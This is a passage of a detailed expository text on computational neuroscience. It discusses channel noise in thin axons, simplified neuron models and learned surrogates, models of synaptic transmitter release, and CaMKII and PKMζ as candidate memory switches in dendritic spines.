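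Simulating that patch one gate at a time takes about 8,500 events per millisecond, even at rest. *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2002) gives densities of 60 sodium and 18 potassium channels per square micrometre, at which the patch would cover 100 square micrometres. A cell body 20 micrometres across has more than 12 times as much membrane and would take over 100,000 events per millisecond. Solving the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes the same amount of computation regardless of the number of channels.

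Channel noise matters most in thin axons. At the same density, an axon 0.2 micrometres in diameter has only about 38 sodium channels per micrometre of length. Each channel also has a larger effect on the voltage, because a thin axon has a high electrical resistance. Halving the diameter of a long axon makes a small current change its voltage about 2.8 times as much. In such thin axons, a single sodium channel that happens to stay open long enough can trigger a spike.

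Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated this in 2005. According to the passage quoted in BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, spontaneous spikes occur more than once every 50 seconds once the diameter falls to a critical value between 0.15 and 0.3 micrometres, depending on the type of axon. Their rate rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner, and below 0.08–0.1 micrometres they make communication impossible. The thinnest axons anatomists have found are about this wide.

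Many working axons are only two or three times thicker. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) gives average diameters of 0.2 micrometres for the parallel fibres of the cerebellum and 0.3 micrometres for local branches of the cortex's pyramidal cells. In the paper's simulations of a 0.2-micrometre axon, about one spontaneous spike appeared per second. Fewer than 1% of spikes failed, but spike timing became less precise along the axon. Its standard deviation grew from 0.38 milliseconds at the start to about 0.6 milliseconds after 2 millimetres, and the information carried fell from about 3.5 to 2.6 bits per spike. Axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

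Those simulations took several months on a cluster of workstations. Such thin axons are hard to record from, so the numbers depend on the model. But when Faisal and Laughlin changed channel densities and other parameters up or down by 50%, the same kinds of error appeared in every axon that could still carry signals.

Adding noise to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes less computation than simulating every gate, but the obvious way of doing it gives wrong results. One version, which Ronald Fox and Yan-nan Lu proposed in 1994, adds random terms to m, h and n. This treats all the gates in the membrane as one pool, whereas a real channel opens only when its own four gates are open together. At the squid axon's resting voltage, the method makes the standard deviation of the fraction of open potassium channels about 40% too small. The percentage error stays the same with more channels, because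 the true and approximate variances shrink by the same factor.

Fox and Lu also proposed adding the noise to the separate channel states, and Goldwyn and Shea-Brown found that this reproduces spike timing well. Pu and Thomas derived an equivalent version with one noise source for each of the 28 reactions. Keeping only the six most important sources made it as fast as any method they tested, with a small loss of accuracy.

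### From four variables to two

The m gates respond to voltage much faster than the others, so modellers can replace m with its steady-state value, α_m/(α_m + β_m), as biochemists do with the enzyme–substrate complex. They can also eliminate h, because it falls by roughly as much as n rises during a spike, a pattern that *Reduced Hodgkin-Huxley models based on the correlation between sodium and potassium gating* (2024) traces to work by Richard FitzHugh in 1961 and John Rinzel in 1985. They replace h with k − n, where k is a constant, but the best value of k falls from 1.0 to about 0.86 when the input current increases tenfold. *The role of ion channels in the transmission of signals along axons* (2023) uses k = 0.71 and combines both shortcuts to reduce the model to two variables.

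The second shortcut works because sodium inactivation and potassium activation happen to have similar speeds and opposite responses to voltage. The two processes occur in different proteins, so a mutation in either protein could disrupt this match.

Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, also uses two variables but replaces the channel equations with a simple formula:

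$$\frac{dv}{dt}=0.04v^2+5v+140-u+I,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=a(bv-u)$$

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, time is in milliseconds, and u stands for potassium activation and sodium inactivation together. When v reaches 30 mV, the program records a spike, resets v to c and adds d to u. The values of a, b, c and d determine the firing pattern. The integrate-and-fire model has only v, which rises with the input, leaks back towards rest and resets at a fixed threshold.

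Izhikevich estimated how many arithmetic operations each model takes to simulate one millisecond of a single compartment, a stretch of membrane with one voltage.

| Model | Variables | Time step | Operations per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 4 | 0.1 ms | 1,200 |
| Morris–Lecar | 2 | 0.1 ms | 600 |
| Izhikevich | 2 | 1 ms | 13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 | 1 ms | 5 |

Having fewer variables accounts for little of the saving in computation. The Morris–Lecar model, which describes barnacle muscle fibres, also has two variables but keeps realistic channel currents, and it needs half as many operations as Hodgkin–Huxley. Izhikevich's model needs far fewer operations because it avoids exponentials and uses time steps ten times as long.

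A step of one millisecond is too long to follow a spike. When v passes 0 in Izhikevich's equation, it is rising at around 140 mV per millisecond, so the next step can overshoot the 30 mV peak by more than 100 mV. The error in the spike's timing can be as large as the jitter from channel noise in a thin axon. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long chose time steps short enough to make each solution accurate, and found that the Hodgkin–Huxley and Izhikevich models then needed about the same amount of computation. The ratio of 1,200 to 13 is therefore a poor guide to the computation each model needs when spike times must be precise.

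The models also differ in how many behaviors of real neurons they can reproduce. Izhikevich lists 20, such as firing in bursts or slowing down during a constant input, and his model can reproduce each with suitable parameters. Integrate-and-fire reproduces three, and he recommends it only for mathematical analysis. But the tests used simple pulses of current, while a neuron in the brain receives input from thousands of synapses. A model that produces the right pattern for a pulse can still fire at the wrong times when given synaptic input.

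### Drugs, mutations and slow changes

Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks sodium channels. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a modeller can represent a dose that blocks half of them by halving g_Na, then predict whether the neuron still fires. Izhikevich's model has no parameter for the number of sodium channels. The modeller could record from a poisoned neuron and refit a, b, c and d, but that would only describe the effect after the experiment. The model also can't predict the effect of a mutation that slows sodium inactivation, because its variable u combines that process with potassium activation.

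Modelling some drugs requires more detail than Hodgkin and Huxley's equations provide. The local anaesthetic lidocaine, for example, binds more strongly to sodium channels that are open or inactivated than to those at rest. A model of its effect has to represent these channel states separately and include extra states for channels with the drug attached.

Even the 14-variable model holds constant several quantities that change in a living neuron. The conductances g_Na and g_K depend on how many channels are in the membrane, and the cell replaces its channels over hours to days. Different mixtures of channels can also produce much the same firing pattern. Kinases phosphorylate channels within seconds to minutes, which can change how many open at a given voltage. The equations hold this slow chemistry fixed, much as the Michaelis–Menten law assumes that the fast chemistry has already reached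 a steady state. This is reasonable for a simulation of a few hundred milliseconds, but the constants change in a neuron that learns or adapts over a day.

Ion concentrations can change sooner, especially in thin axons. Changing the voltage by 100 mV takes about 6,000 ions per square micrometre of membrane. If the cell starts with 10 millimolar sodium, one spike raises the concentration by about 0.03% in a cell body 20 micrometres across, but by at least 2% in an axon 0.2 micrometres across. Without pumps to remove sodium, its concentration in the axon would double within 50 spikes.

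The reversal voltages depend on these concentrations. For potassium at body temperature,

$$E_K=26.7\ \text{mV}\times\ln\frac{[K^+]_{out}}{[K^+]_{in}}.$$

If the potassium concentration is 140 millimolar inside the neuron, a rise from 3.5 to 10 millimolar outside, as can happen during a seizure, moves E_K from −99 to −71 mV. This shift makes the neuron more excitable, and a model with a fixed E_K leaves it out.

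### Learned replacements for detailed neurons

Most neurons are too large to describe with a single voltage. A compartment model divides the cell into short compartments, each with its own voltage and channel variables. Each compartment takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, so a neuron with 154 compartments takes about 185,000. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the output of such models with less computation.

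Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, reduced a 154-compartment pyramidal cell to its cell body. They kept the equations for the channels there and trained a small neural network to supply the current from the missing branches:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt}=I_{known}+f(V,z),\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=g(V,z)$$

Two learned variables, z, summarise the state of the branches. The reduced model closely matched the original's voltage and spike timing and stayed accurate for inputs twice as long as those in training. It ran up to 10 times faster, well short of 154 because evaluating the neural network takes time. A modeller can still change the channels in the cell body. But the equations for z have no input term of their own, so the model can't include synapses on the branches, where most of a pyramidal cell's synapses are. Beck and colleagues tested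 the method only on simulated data.

They also used a neural network to recover the behaviour of an unknown potassium channel from one simulated voltage recording. This worked in 85% of runs with clean data and 40% of runs with the noisiest data. Sodium channels are harder to recover because different m and h gates can produce nearly the same current.

Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, replaced the whole simulation with neural networks. They started with detailed models of human inhibitory neurons, with up to 60 fitted versions of each neuron because no single version reproduces all its variability. For each of three cell types, they trained one neural network to predict the voltage at the cell body over time from an input current and a few measured features of the neuron. The detailed simulator took about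 3.6 seconds per response. The neural network took about a millisecond when it handled five at once, which is 3,640 times faster. The simulator ran only one response at a time, so running several simulations in parallel would narrow the gap.

The neural network's voltage error was 1.7–2.7%, while its spike counts were off by 12–19%. Voltage error is a weak test because spikes take up little of each recording. A version that received no features of the neuron never fired, yet its voltage error was only 8%. On two neurons left out of training, the full version also had a voltage error of about 8%, and its spike counts were off by 53%. The detailed models' spike counts differ from the real recordings by 35–50%, so for neurons in the training set, the neural network adds less error than the detailed models already have.

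Ghafourpour and colleagues trained and tested the neural network only on constant currents, but the input to a neuron in the brain changes from one millisecond to the next. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) describes a related model that also works across different families of stimuli. It predicts a range of possible responses to each current instead of one, but it is slower. The range comes from differences between fitted versions of the detailed models. Those models are deterministic, so the range does not include channel noise.

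Ghafourpour and colleagues give their neural network features such as the neuron's resting voltage and the number of spikes it fires in a standard test, but no channel conductances. To predict the effect of a drug that blocks potassium channels, a modeller would therefore first have to run the detailed simulation with fewer potassium channels.

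## Transmitter release at a synapse: when nanometre distances matter

At most synapses a spike cannot cross to the next neuron, so a chemical transmitter such as glutamate carries the signal. The transmitter is stored in vesicles, which are membrane sacs inside a small swelling of the axon called a bouton. A few vesicles are docked at the active zone, the patch of membrane that faces the receiving cell. The spike opens calcium channels, and calcium ions flow in and bind to synaptotagmin, a sensor protein for vesicle release. A vesicle then fuses with the membrane and empties its transmitter into the gap between the cells. *Presynaptic endoplasmic reticulum regulates short-term plasticity in hippocampal synapses* (Singh, Bartol and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 10–20% of spikes release any transmitter at the hippocampal synapses where axons from region CA3 contact cells in region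 CA1.

### Calcium near an open channel

A calcium channel that passes 0.2 picoamperes, a realistic current, lets in about 620,000 ions per second. The ions spread out from its mouth in a widening hemisphere, so during a steady flow the concentration is inversely proportional to the distance r:

$$c(r)=\frac{J}{2\pi D r}$$

J is the number of ions per second and D is their diffusion constant, about 220 square micrometres per second inside a cell. The formula gives 75 micromolar at 10 nanometres and 7.5 micromolar at 100 nanometres, compared with 0.1 micromolar at rest. Ions diffuse 100 nanometres in only about 8 microseconds, so the peak follows the channel's opening and closing almost immediately. A spike keeps the channels open for less than a millisecond. Buffers, which are proteins that bind calcium, lower the peak further by binding ions as they diffuse.

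Averaging calcium over the whole terminal hides this peak. Schneggenburger and Neher (2000), in *Intracellular calcium dependence of transmitter release rates at a fast central synapse*, studied the calyx of Held, a giant terminal in the auditory brainstem. They estimated that for half a millisecond the sensor there is exposed to about 25 micromolar calcium, roughly 50 times the average concentration after a spike.

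### Five ions to release a vesicle

Calcium dyes cannot follow such a small, brief peak, so Schneggenburger and Neher made the concentration uniform instead. They filled the terminal with a compound that holds calcium until a flash of light breaks it. After the flash, the dye and the sensor were exposed to the same concentration, and the current in the receiving cell revealed how many vesicles had fused. A step to 10 micromolar released about 80% of the available vesicles in under 3 milliseconds. Between 2 and 8 micromolar, the peak release rate rose as the 4.2th power of the calcium concentration. They explained this with a sensor that has to bind five ions:

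$$V_0\rightleftharpoons V_1\rightleftharpoons V_2\rightleftharpoons V_3\rightleftharpoons V_4\rightleftharpoons V_5\xrightarrow{\;\gamma\;}\text{fused}$$

$$V_n\to V_{n+1}:\ (5-n)\,k_{on}[\text{Ca}^{2+}],\qquad V_n\to V_{n-1}:\ n\,k_{off}\,b^{\,n-1}$$

Vₙ is a vesicle whose sensor holds n ions. The fitted values are k_on = 9 × 10⁷ per molar per second, k_off = 9,500 per second, γ = 6,000 per second and b = 0.25. A lone ion leaves after about 0.1 milliseconds, but each additional ion makes all the bound ions leave four times more slowly. The sensor therefore seldom fills unless many ions arrive almost together. At very low calcium concentrations, release rises with the fifth power of the concentration. The exponent falls to about four at higher concentrations, where many sensors already hold some ions, so halving the calcium there cuts release about sixteenfold. Above 10 micromolar, the curve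 flattens.

With these rates, using the average concentration greatly underestimates release. The calyx has about 1,800 vesicles ready for release. If all their sensors were exposed to the average of 0.5 micromolar, the scheme predicts that about 0.0015 vesicles would be released in 2 milliseconds, whereas a real spike releases about 180.

The fourth power also magnifies the effect of small differences in position. Moving a sensor from 20 to 30 nanometres from a single channel lowers the calcium by a third and release by about 80%. The same 10 nanometres matter less far from a large cluster of channels. Garcia, Bartol and Sejnowski (2022), in *Multiscale modeling of presynaptic dynamics from molecular to mesoscale*, simulated sensors at least 160 nanometres from a cluster and found that peak calcium fell by a factor of e every 204 nanometres. At that rate, moving a sensor 10 nanometres farther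 away reduces release by about 18%.

The five-site scheme describes the response well, but the real mechanism may be different. *Allosteric stabilization of calcium and phosphoinositide dual binding engages several synaptotagmins* fits calyx data with a model in which synaptotagmins bind a membrane lipid as well as calcium. The model needs at least three lipid-binding slots per vesicle to fit the data. In *The release of inhibition model reproduces kinetics and plasticity of neurotransmitter release*, calcium removes a clamp that holds the vesicle back, and different arrangements of the clamp give exponents from 2.7 to 4.3. The calcium sensitivity is also uncertain. *Modelling Vesicular Release at Hippocampal Synapses* (Nadkarni, Bartol and colleagues, 2010) points out that two published models of the calyx reach a 25% release probability at very different peak calcium concentrations, 8.8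 and about 50 micromolar.

### A hippocampal synapse, molecule by molecule

Nadkarni and colleagues simulated a CA3–CA1 synapse with MCell, a particle-tracking program. They modelled the bouton as a box of 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 micrometres containing seven docked vesicles, a cluster of calcium channels, the buffer protein calbindin and pumps that expel calcium. Each vesicle had a fast calcium sensor with five binding sites and a slow one with two. With 48 channels 250 nanometres from the vesicles, 20% of spikes caused a release.

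They started from a published sensor model of the calyx and adjusted it until release after a spike decayed as in hippocampal recordings, with a fast part lasting about 7 milliseconds and a slow part lasting about 140. To do this, they slowed the rate at which calcium leaves the slow sensor fivefold, and made that sensor trigger fusion 40 times more slowly than the fast one. They also added a pause of about 6 milliseconds after each release, because without it the decay times changed with the release probability. Experimental evidence on whether the pause exists is conflicting. The model also predicted a still faster part, lasting 0.65 milliseconds, which recordings from this synapse were too coarse to show.

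Singh and colleagues replaced the box with a bouton of 0.39 cubic micrometres, reconstructed from electron microscope images of rat hippocampus. They added the endoplasmic reticulum, with its pumps and release channels. This calcium store was present in all of the roughly 400 boutons examined. They tuned the pumps to match measurements of how fast the store refills and how much calcium it holds. In one set of 2,000 simulated spikes, 194 triggered the release of at least one vesicle.

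Singh and colleagues' main prediction concerns facilitation, the increase in release when a second spike follows soon after the first. The store's pumps bind calcium quickly and let some of it go slowly, which lowers release at the first spike and leaves more calcium for the second. With the pumps blocked, the simulated synapse released more at first but facilitated less, and it no longer matched recordings. Earlier experiments had also found weaker facilitation after blocking the store. This agreement is good evidence for the store's role because the model was not adjusted to fit the facilitation data.

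Simulating 50 milliseconds took about 20 minutes, 24,000 times as long as the real event. Estimating release probabilities required 1,000 to 5,000 such trials for each condition. If each trial occupies one processor core, 2,000 trials need about 670 core-hours. Simulating a neuron's 10,000 synapses in real time would then need 240 million cores.

### Where the channels are

A few calcium channels close to the vesicles can give the same release probability as many channels further away. The distant arrangement lets in more calcium, so more remains when the next spike arrives. Nadkarni, Bartol and colleagues (2012), in *Short-term plasticity constrains spatial organization of a hippocampal presynaptic terminal*, used this difference to infer the arrangement from recordings. Two spikes 40 milliseconds apart typically give a facilitation ratio of 2.5 at this hippocampal synapse. Their simulations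 required about 70 channels some 300 nanometres from the active zone to reproduce that ratio.

That distance is probably too large. *The number and organization of Ca2+ channels in the active zone* (2012) studied synapses of the same type and disputed that efficient release needs many channels. *Recruitment of release sites underlies chemical presynaptic potentiation* used super-resolution microscopy to measure the distance from one type of calcium channel to a protein that marks release sites. The distances were shorter in CA1 than at the mossy fibre synapses in CA3, where *Similarity and Diversity of Presynaptic Molecules at Neuromuscular Junctions and Central Synapses* estimates the distance at about 80 nanometres. Singh and colleagues reply that other channel types may lie further away. But they also found that distant channels alone could not produce enough facilitation, which weakens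 the case for inferring the distance from facilitation. At another synapse, *Rapid regulation of vesicle priming explains synaptic facilitation* attributes facilitation to vesicles quickly becoming ready for release.

### From molecules to a formula

Counting the molecules in each state, instead of following each one, can reduce computing time. Wagner, Bartol and colleagues (2021) did this for the calcium channels and for calbindin in *Markov Chain Abstractions of Electrochemical Reaction-Diffusion in Synaptic Transmission for Neuromorphic Computing*. The simulation time fell from 139 seconds to 9.4 for the channels and from 29 to 2.4 for calbindin, and the results agreed closely. Their version does not yet include diffusion, so it cannot give the calcium concentration at the sensor.

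Garcia and colleagues kept the effect of distance but removed the molecules. They used MCell to calculate calcium at different distances, fed it into equations for the sensors, and fitted the release rate of one vesicle after a spike with

$$r(t)=r_0+\sum_c\frac{P_c}{\tau_c}\,e^{-t/\tau_c}.$$

Here r₀ is the rate of spontaneous release, and each P_c is the expected number of releases from a component that decays over a time τ_c. The fast sensor needs four components and the slow sensor needs three. Each component has five constants, P_c, τ_c and three for the random delay before calcium arrives, so a single spike at one distance takes 35 constants before accounting for facilitation.

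Large network models usually use something much simpler. Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram published their model in 1997 to describe depression, the decline in release during a series of spikes, at synapses between pyramidal cells in the cortex. They and others soon extended it to facilitation. *Computational models of neurotransmission at cerebellar synapses* lists its use in simulations of the neocortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It has two variables, the fraction R of the vesicle supply that is available and the fraction u of that supply that a spike releases. Between spikes, both return to their resting values:

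$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{1-R}{\tau_R},\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=\frac{U-u}{\tau_F}$$

A spike releases uR. The supply then drops to R − uR, and u rises to u + U(1 − u) to represent leftover calcium. *Unified pre- and postsynaptic long-term plasticity enables reliable and flexible learning* gives τ_R = 200 milliseconds and τ_F = 50 milliseconds as typical for synapses between pyramidal cells. With U = 0.5 and a spike every 20 milliseconds, the model gives:

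| Spike | Supply R | Fraction u | Release uR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

For the second spike, R has recovered from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5e^(−20/200) = 0.55, and u has fallen from 0.75 to 0.5 + 0.25e^(−20/50) = 0.67. Although u keeps rising from one spike to the next, the supply runs down faster, so the fifth spike releases 20% as much as the first. With U = 0.1, release rises from 0.10 to 0.15 by the third spike and then starts to fall.

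### How far the reduction holds

With fitted constants, the model reproduces the average depression recorded between cortical pyramidal cells, but it does less well with strong facilitation. In the version above, one spike can raise u from U to at most U(2 − U), so the second spike always releases less than twice as much as the first. This version therefore cannot reproduce the typical ratio of 2.5 at CA3–CA1 synapses. *Linear-nonlinear cascades capture synaptic dynamics* describes a version that removes this limit by using a separate constant for the size of the jump. But the jumps still shrink as u rises, whereas under a fourth-power law equal additions of calcium have a growing effect until the sensor saturates.

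The equations also leave out release failures. In the model, a synapse that releases 0.2 vesicles per spike on average releases a fifth of a vesicle every time, while a real one usually releases nothing. This is easy to fix. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* uses a stochastic version in which whole vesicles leave and return at random. With five release sites and the values in the table, the chance of a failure would be 3% at the first spike and 59% at the fifth, and the average release would stay the same. But the sites are independent, so this version leaves out any pause after a release. That makes little difference at a release probability of 20%, where Nadkarni and colleagues estimated that two or more vesicles would fuse on only 2% of spikes even without the pause.

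The simpler model also omits spontaneous release, because its vesicles are released only when a spike arrives. Without any spikes, the 2010 MCell model released a vesicle about every 8 seconds, slightly more often than the one per 10 to 100 seconds seen in recordings. A modeller can add spontaneous release at a fixed rate, but the real rate depends on resting calcium. The simpler model also places all the release caused by a spike at a single instant. In the MCell simulations with a 20% release probability, about 13% of the release caused by a spike belonged to a slow component that lasts over 100 milliseconds.

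The model has no variable for channel position, so if the channels moved, a modeller would have to refit both U and the amount of facilitation. Channels do seem to move in living animals. EGTA, a slow buffer, can bind calcium only if the ions have far enough to travel. It reduces release at the calyx in young rats, but *Similarity and Diversity of Presynaptic Molecules at Neuromuscular Junctions and Central Synapses* reports no effect by 21 days after birth, which suggests that the channels and sensors have moved closer together. Constants fitted to the young synapse would not predict the older one's response to EGTA.

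Drugs cause the same difficulty. Suppose a toxin blocks half the calcium channels. If dozens of distant channels supply each vesicle, calcium at the sensor halves and release falls up to sixteenfold. If each vesicle depends on one channel beside it, half the vesicles lose their supply and release halves. The Tsodyks–Markram model can represent either outcome with a smaller U, but it can't predict which will occur. *Short-term synaptic plasticity modulates the outcome of neurodegenerative diseases* represents treatments by changing the two time constants, so the modeller has to choose the treatment's effect on the synapse beforehand. With Singh and colleagues' model, a modeller can switch off the store's pumps, as the drug thapsigargin does, and calculate the change in facilitation.

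## Lasting changes in synaptic strength: the chemistry inside a dendritic spine

Changes in transmitter release like those in the Tsodyks–Markram model fade within seconds, so they can't store a memory for long. Many longer-lasting changes happen on the receiving side of the synapse. At most excitatory synapses, this side is a dendritic spine, a tiny bulb on a branch of the receiving neuron. The spine's membrane contains AMPA receptors, channels that open when glutamate binds to them. Adding AMPA receptors strengthens the synapse, and removing them weakens it. A few seconds of strong stimulation can strengthen a synapse for hours in a slice of brain tissue and for at least a year in a living animal. This lasting increase in strength is called long-term potentiation (LTP), and a lasting decrease is called long-term depression (LTD). Many neuroscientists think the brain stores memories through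 LTP and LTD.

Calcium triggers both changes. It enters the spine mainly through NMDA receptors, which also bind glutamate but are normally blocked by a magnesium ion. The ion leaves only when the neuron's voltage rises, so calcium enters when the sending and receiving cells are active together. The calcium binds to calmodulin, a small protein with four binding sites. Calcium-bound calmodulin activates two enzymes with opposing effects, the kinase CaMKII and the phosphatase calcineurin. Calcineurin responds to lower calcium concentrations, so a modest rise in calcium leads to the removal of phosphates and AMPA receptors. CaMKII is far more abundant, and its effect dominates at higher concentrations. Another phosphatase, PP1, removes phosphates from CaMKII.

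In the account that Lisman, Yasuda and Raghavachari reviewed in 2012, active CaMKII moves to the synapse, attaches to NMDA receptors and phosphorylates parts of the AMPA receptors. The last step is now in doubt because LTP does not require the best-known phosphorylation site on the AMPA receptor, according to Rumian, Barker and colleagues (2024) in *LTP expression mediated by autonomous activity of GluN2B-bound CaMKII*. They consider another CaMKII target, the protein SynGAP, a compelling possibility. Phosphorylated SynGAP leaves the synapse, which allows AMPA receptors to accumulate there.

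The reactions in a spine involve very few molecules. In a spine of 0.1 femtolitres, a tenth of the volume of an *E. coli* cell, a concentration of 1 micromolar is about 60 molecules, and a resting calcium concentration of 0.1 micromolar is 6 free ions. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns and Robust to In Vivo-like Variability* (2022) uses a rule in which a synapse weakens if calcium stays above 0.33 micromolar for more than 28 milliseconds, and strengthens if it stays above 0.53 micromolar for at least 3.3 milliseconds. In this spine, the two thresholds would be 20 and 32 ions. If the count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, it varies by four or five ions from one instant to the next. The average over 28 milliseconds is much steadier, because ions cross the spine in well under a millisecond.

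### Joining the pathways

In 1999, Upinder Bhalla and Ravi Iyengar published *Emergent Properties of Networks of Biological Signaling Pathways*, which joined models of several pathways found in neurons, including the chain from the EGF receptor to Erk, the pathways through the kinases PKA and PKC, and the calcium pathway through CaMKII. *Mathematical modeling of intracellular signaling pathways* (2006) describes how Bhalla and his coworkers built such networks. They wrote each pathway in mass-action form, with two steps for every enzyme, and compared its behaviour with experiments before connecting it to other pathways.

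The joined network had a bistable switch. PKC stimulates the chain that activates Erk, Erk activates an enzyme that releases arachidonic acid, and arachidonic acid helps activate PKC. The response to a weak or brief dose of EGF died away, but a strong and long enough dose kept the loop active after the EGF was gone. Bhalla and Iyengar suggested that cells could store information this way.

The rate constants came from published experiments, largely on purified proteins in test tubes. These measurements show that the loop is plausible, but a spine may have different concentrations and may hold some of the proteins in place. The model also used rate equations, so it couldn't show how long the switch would stay in one state before random events flipped it.

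### A switch made of CaMKII

CaMKII is a more popular candidate for a memory switch because it can phosphorylate itself. Each molecule, or holoenzyme, has twelve subunits in two rings of six. Once a subunit has a phosphate at site T286, it stays active after calmodulin leaves. It can then phosphorylate the next subunit in its ring if calmodulin is bound to that subunit.

*Mechanisms of Ca2+/calmodulin-dependent kinase II activation in single dendritic spines* (Chang, Nakahata and colleagues, 2019) gives each CaMKII subunit five states: inactive, bound to calmodulin, phosphorylated with calmodulin, and two phosphorylated forms without it. The twelve subunits, in two rings of six, have 5¹² arrangements, or about 244 million. If the rings act independently, a modeller can treat each one separately, with 5⁶ = 15,625 arrangements, or 2,635 if rotations of the same pattern count as one. Rule-based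 simulation avoids listing even these. With only two states per subunit, phosphorylated or not, a ring has 14 distinct patterns.

*The Stability of a Stochastic CaMKII Switch* (Miller, Zhabotinsky and colleagues, 2005) used the two-state description to simulate how long a synapse could stay "on". At resting calcium, a ring without phosphates takes about 3.5 hours to gain its first, because two neighbouring subunits must both have calmodulin bound. After that, an available subunit gains a phosphate in about 4 minutes. PP1 removes a phosphate in about 5 minutes when few subunits are phosphorylated, which keeps the switch off. When many are phosphorylated, they occupy so much of the PP1 that a given phosphate lasts nearly an hour, and the switch stays on.

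The cell also replaces each holoenzyme after about 30 hours on average, usually with one that has no phosphates. In the "on" state, the remaining holoenzymes keep PP1 occupied long enough for the new one to become phosphorylated. The switch can therefore stay on after its original molecules have been replaced, but it turns off if too many are replaced within a few hours. Miller and colleagues found such a cluster of replacements before every spontaneous change to "off" that they examined.

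With four holoenzymes, the simulated switch lasted for days to weeks, and with eight it lasted for months. Each additional holoenzyme nearly doubled the lifetime. If the lifetime doubled each time, a switch that lasted one week with four holoenzymes would last 79 years with sixteen. A typical synapse has about 30 holoenzymes, so random flips do not rule out a lifelong memory.

However, the simulated switch is sensitive to its rate constants and surroundings. Miller and colleagues chose rates that made the two states about equally stable, and adjusted the least certain constants to maximise the lifetime. With everything else fixed, the most sensitive constant could change by only about 10% before the switch lost its two stable states. Average calcium had to stay within several percent of its set level. When the numbers of both CaMKII and PP1 molecules drifted slowly, a switch with an average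 of 16 holoenzymes lasted less than 10 years. If CaMKII could diffuse freely in and out of the synapse, there would be no switch.

Other models of the switch needed similar adjustments. *Molecular Switches at the Synapse Emerge from Receptor and Kinase Traffic* (2005), by Arnd Hayer and Bhalla, changed some reaction rates and the PP1 concentration at the synapse to get two stable states. It turned the CaMKII switch on with 500 seconds of high calcium, whereas Miller and colleagues used a 2-second pulse. *Subunit exchange enhances information retention by CaMKII in dendritic spines* (2018) replaced the Michaelis–Menten law for PP1 with mass-action steps and let holoenzymes swap subunits, which made the stored state more durable.

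### Does CaMKII stay active?

To see whether real CaMKII stays on, experimenters tag it with fluorescent proteins that reveal when it changes shape. Chang and colleagues describe experiments in which a laser released glutamate next to a single spine about every two seconds. CaMKII activity rose in steps for about ten seconds. After the last pulse, part of the activity faded over about 6 seconds and the rest over about a minute.

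The sensor could miss a small group of molecules, so this apparently strong evidence against a switch that lasts for years is not conclusive. *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* (2023) cites an estimate that only about 1% of the active CaMKII in a spine is attached to NMDA receptors. The sensor also measures the enzyme's shape, not its activity. Otmakhov, Regmi and Lisman (2015), in *Fast Decay of CaMKII FRET Sensor Signal in Spines after LTP Induction*, used drugs that block phosphatases and concluded that loss of phosphates does not cause the fast decline. The signal can therefore fall while T286 is still phosphorylated.

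Blocking the enzyme is a more direct test, but as *LTP induction by structural rather than enzymatic functions of CaMKII* (2023) explains, the older drugs and mutations also interfered with CaMKII's attachment to GluN2B, a part of the NMDA receptor. When they abolished LTP, the experiment could not show whether the synapse needed CaMKII to phosphorylate something or needed only its presence there.

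Rumian and colleagues used newer inhibitors that leave CaMKII attached to GluN2B. When they added one of these, AS397, to hippocampal slices a minute after inducing LTP, the synapses returned to their original strength, but when they added it after 15 minutes, LTP continued. They also tested mice whose CaMKII can't be phosphorylated at T286. These mice normally don't produce LTP, but the inhibitors helped CaMKII attach to GluN2B, and LTP appeared and persisted after the drug was washed out. On this evidence, phosphorylation at T286 is needed to start LTP but not to maintain it.

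Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) disagree about T286. In *CaMKII autophosphorylation is the only enzymatic event required for synaptic memory*, they conclude that CaMKII must keep its phosphate at that site to maintain LTP. They made a mutant CaMKII that is stuck in the active shape but can't phosphorylate anything, and it strengthened synapses about threefold, as much as a working version did. They then applied a drug that detaches CaMKII from GluN2B, and the synapses stayed weak after they removed the drug. When they also blocked phosphatases, the synapses recovered.

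The recovery shows that CaMKII needs the phosphate to reattach after a drug has detached it. It is weaker evidence that CaMKII needs the phosphate while it remains attached, and the mice without a working T286 site suggest that it doesn't. *The CaMKII D135N mutation blocks kinase activity and reduces GluN2B binding* (2026) found that the mutation also weakens attachment to GluN2B. This is a minor problem, because the mutant can still attach and so still supports the view that CaMKII has a structural role.

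Neither result fits the switch of Miller and colleagues well. That switch works only if CaMKII keeps phosphorylating new molecules for as long as the memory lasts, so an inhibitor should erase LTP at any time, though possibly only after many hours. CaMKII could still maintain the synapse by staying attached, but then a model needs another explanation for how new molecules replace old ones. The model might not need the twelve subunits, though. *CaMKII monomers are sufficient for GluN2B binding, co-condensation, and synaptic potentiation* (2025) reports that single subunits can perform these functions, so most of the 244 million arrangements may not affect them.

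### KIBRA and PKMζ

The main alternative to CaMKII is PKMζ, a kinase that is active as soon as the cell makes it. It has no switch to reset, but it breaks down within days, and nothing obvious directs it to the right synapses. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues propose in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* (2024) that the scaffold protein KIBRA marks active synapses and holds PKMζ there.

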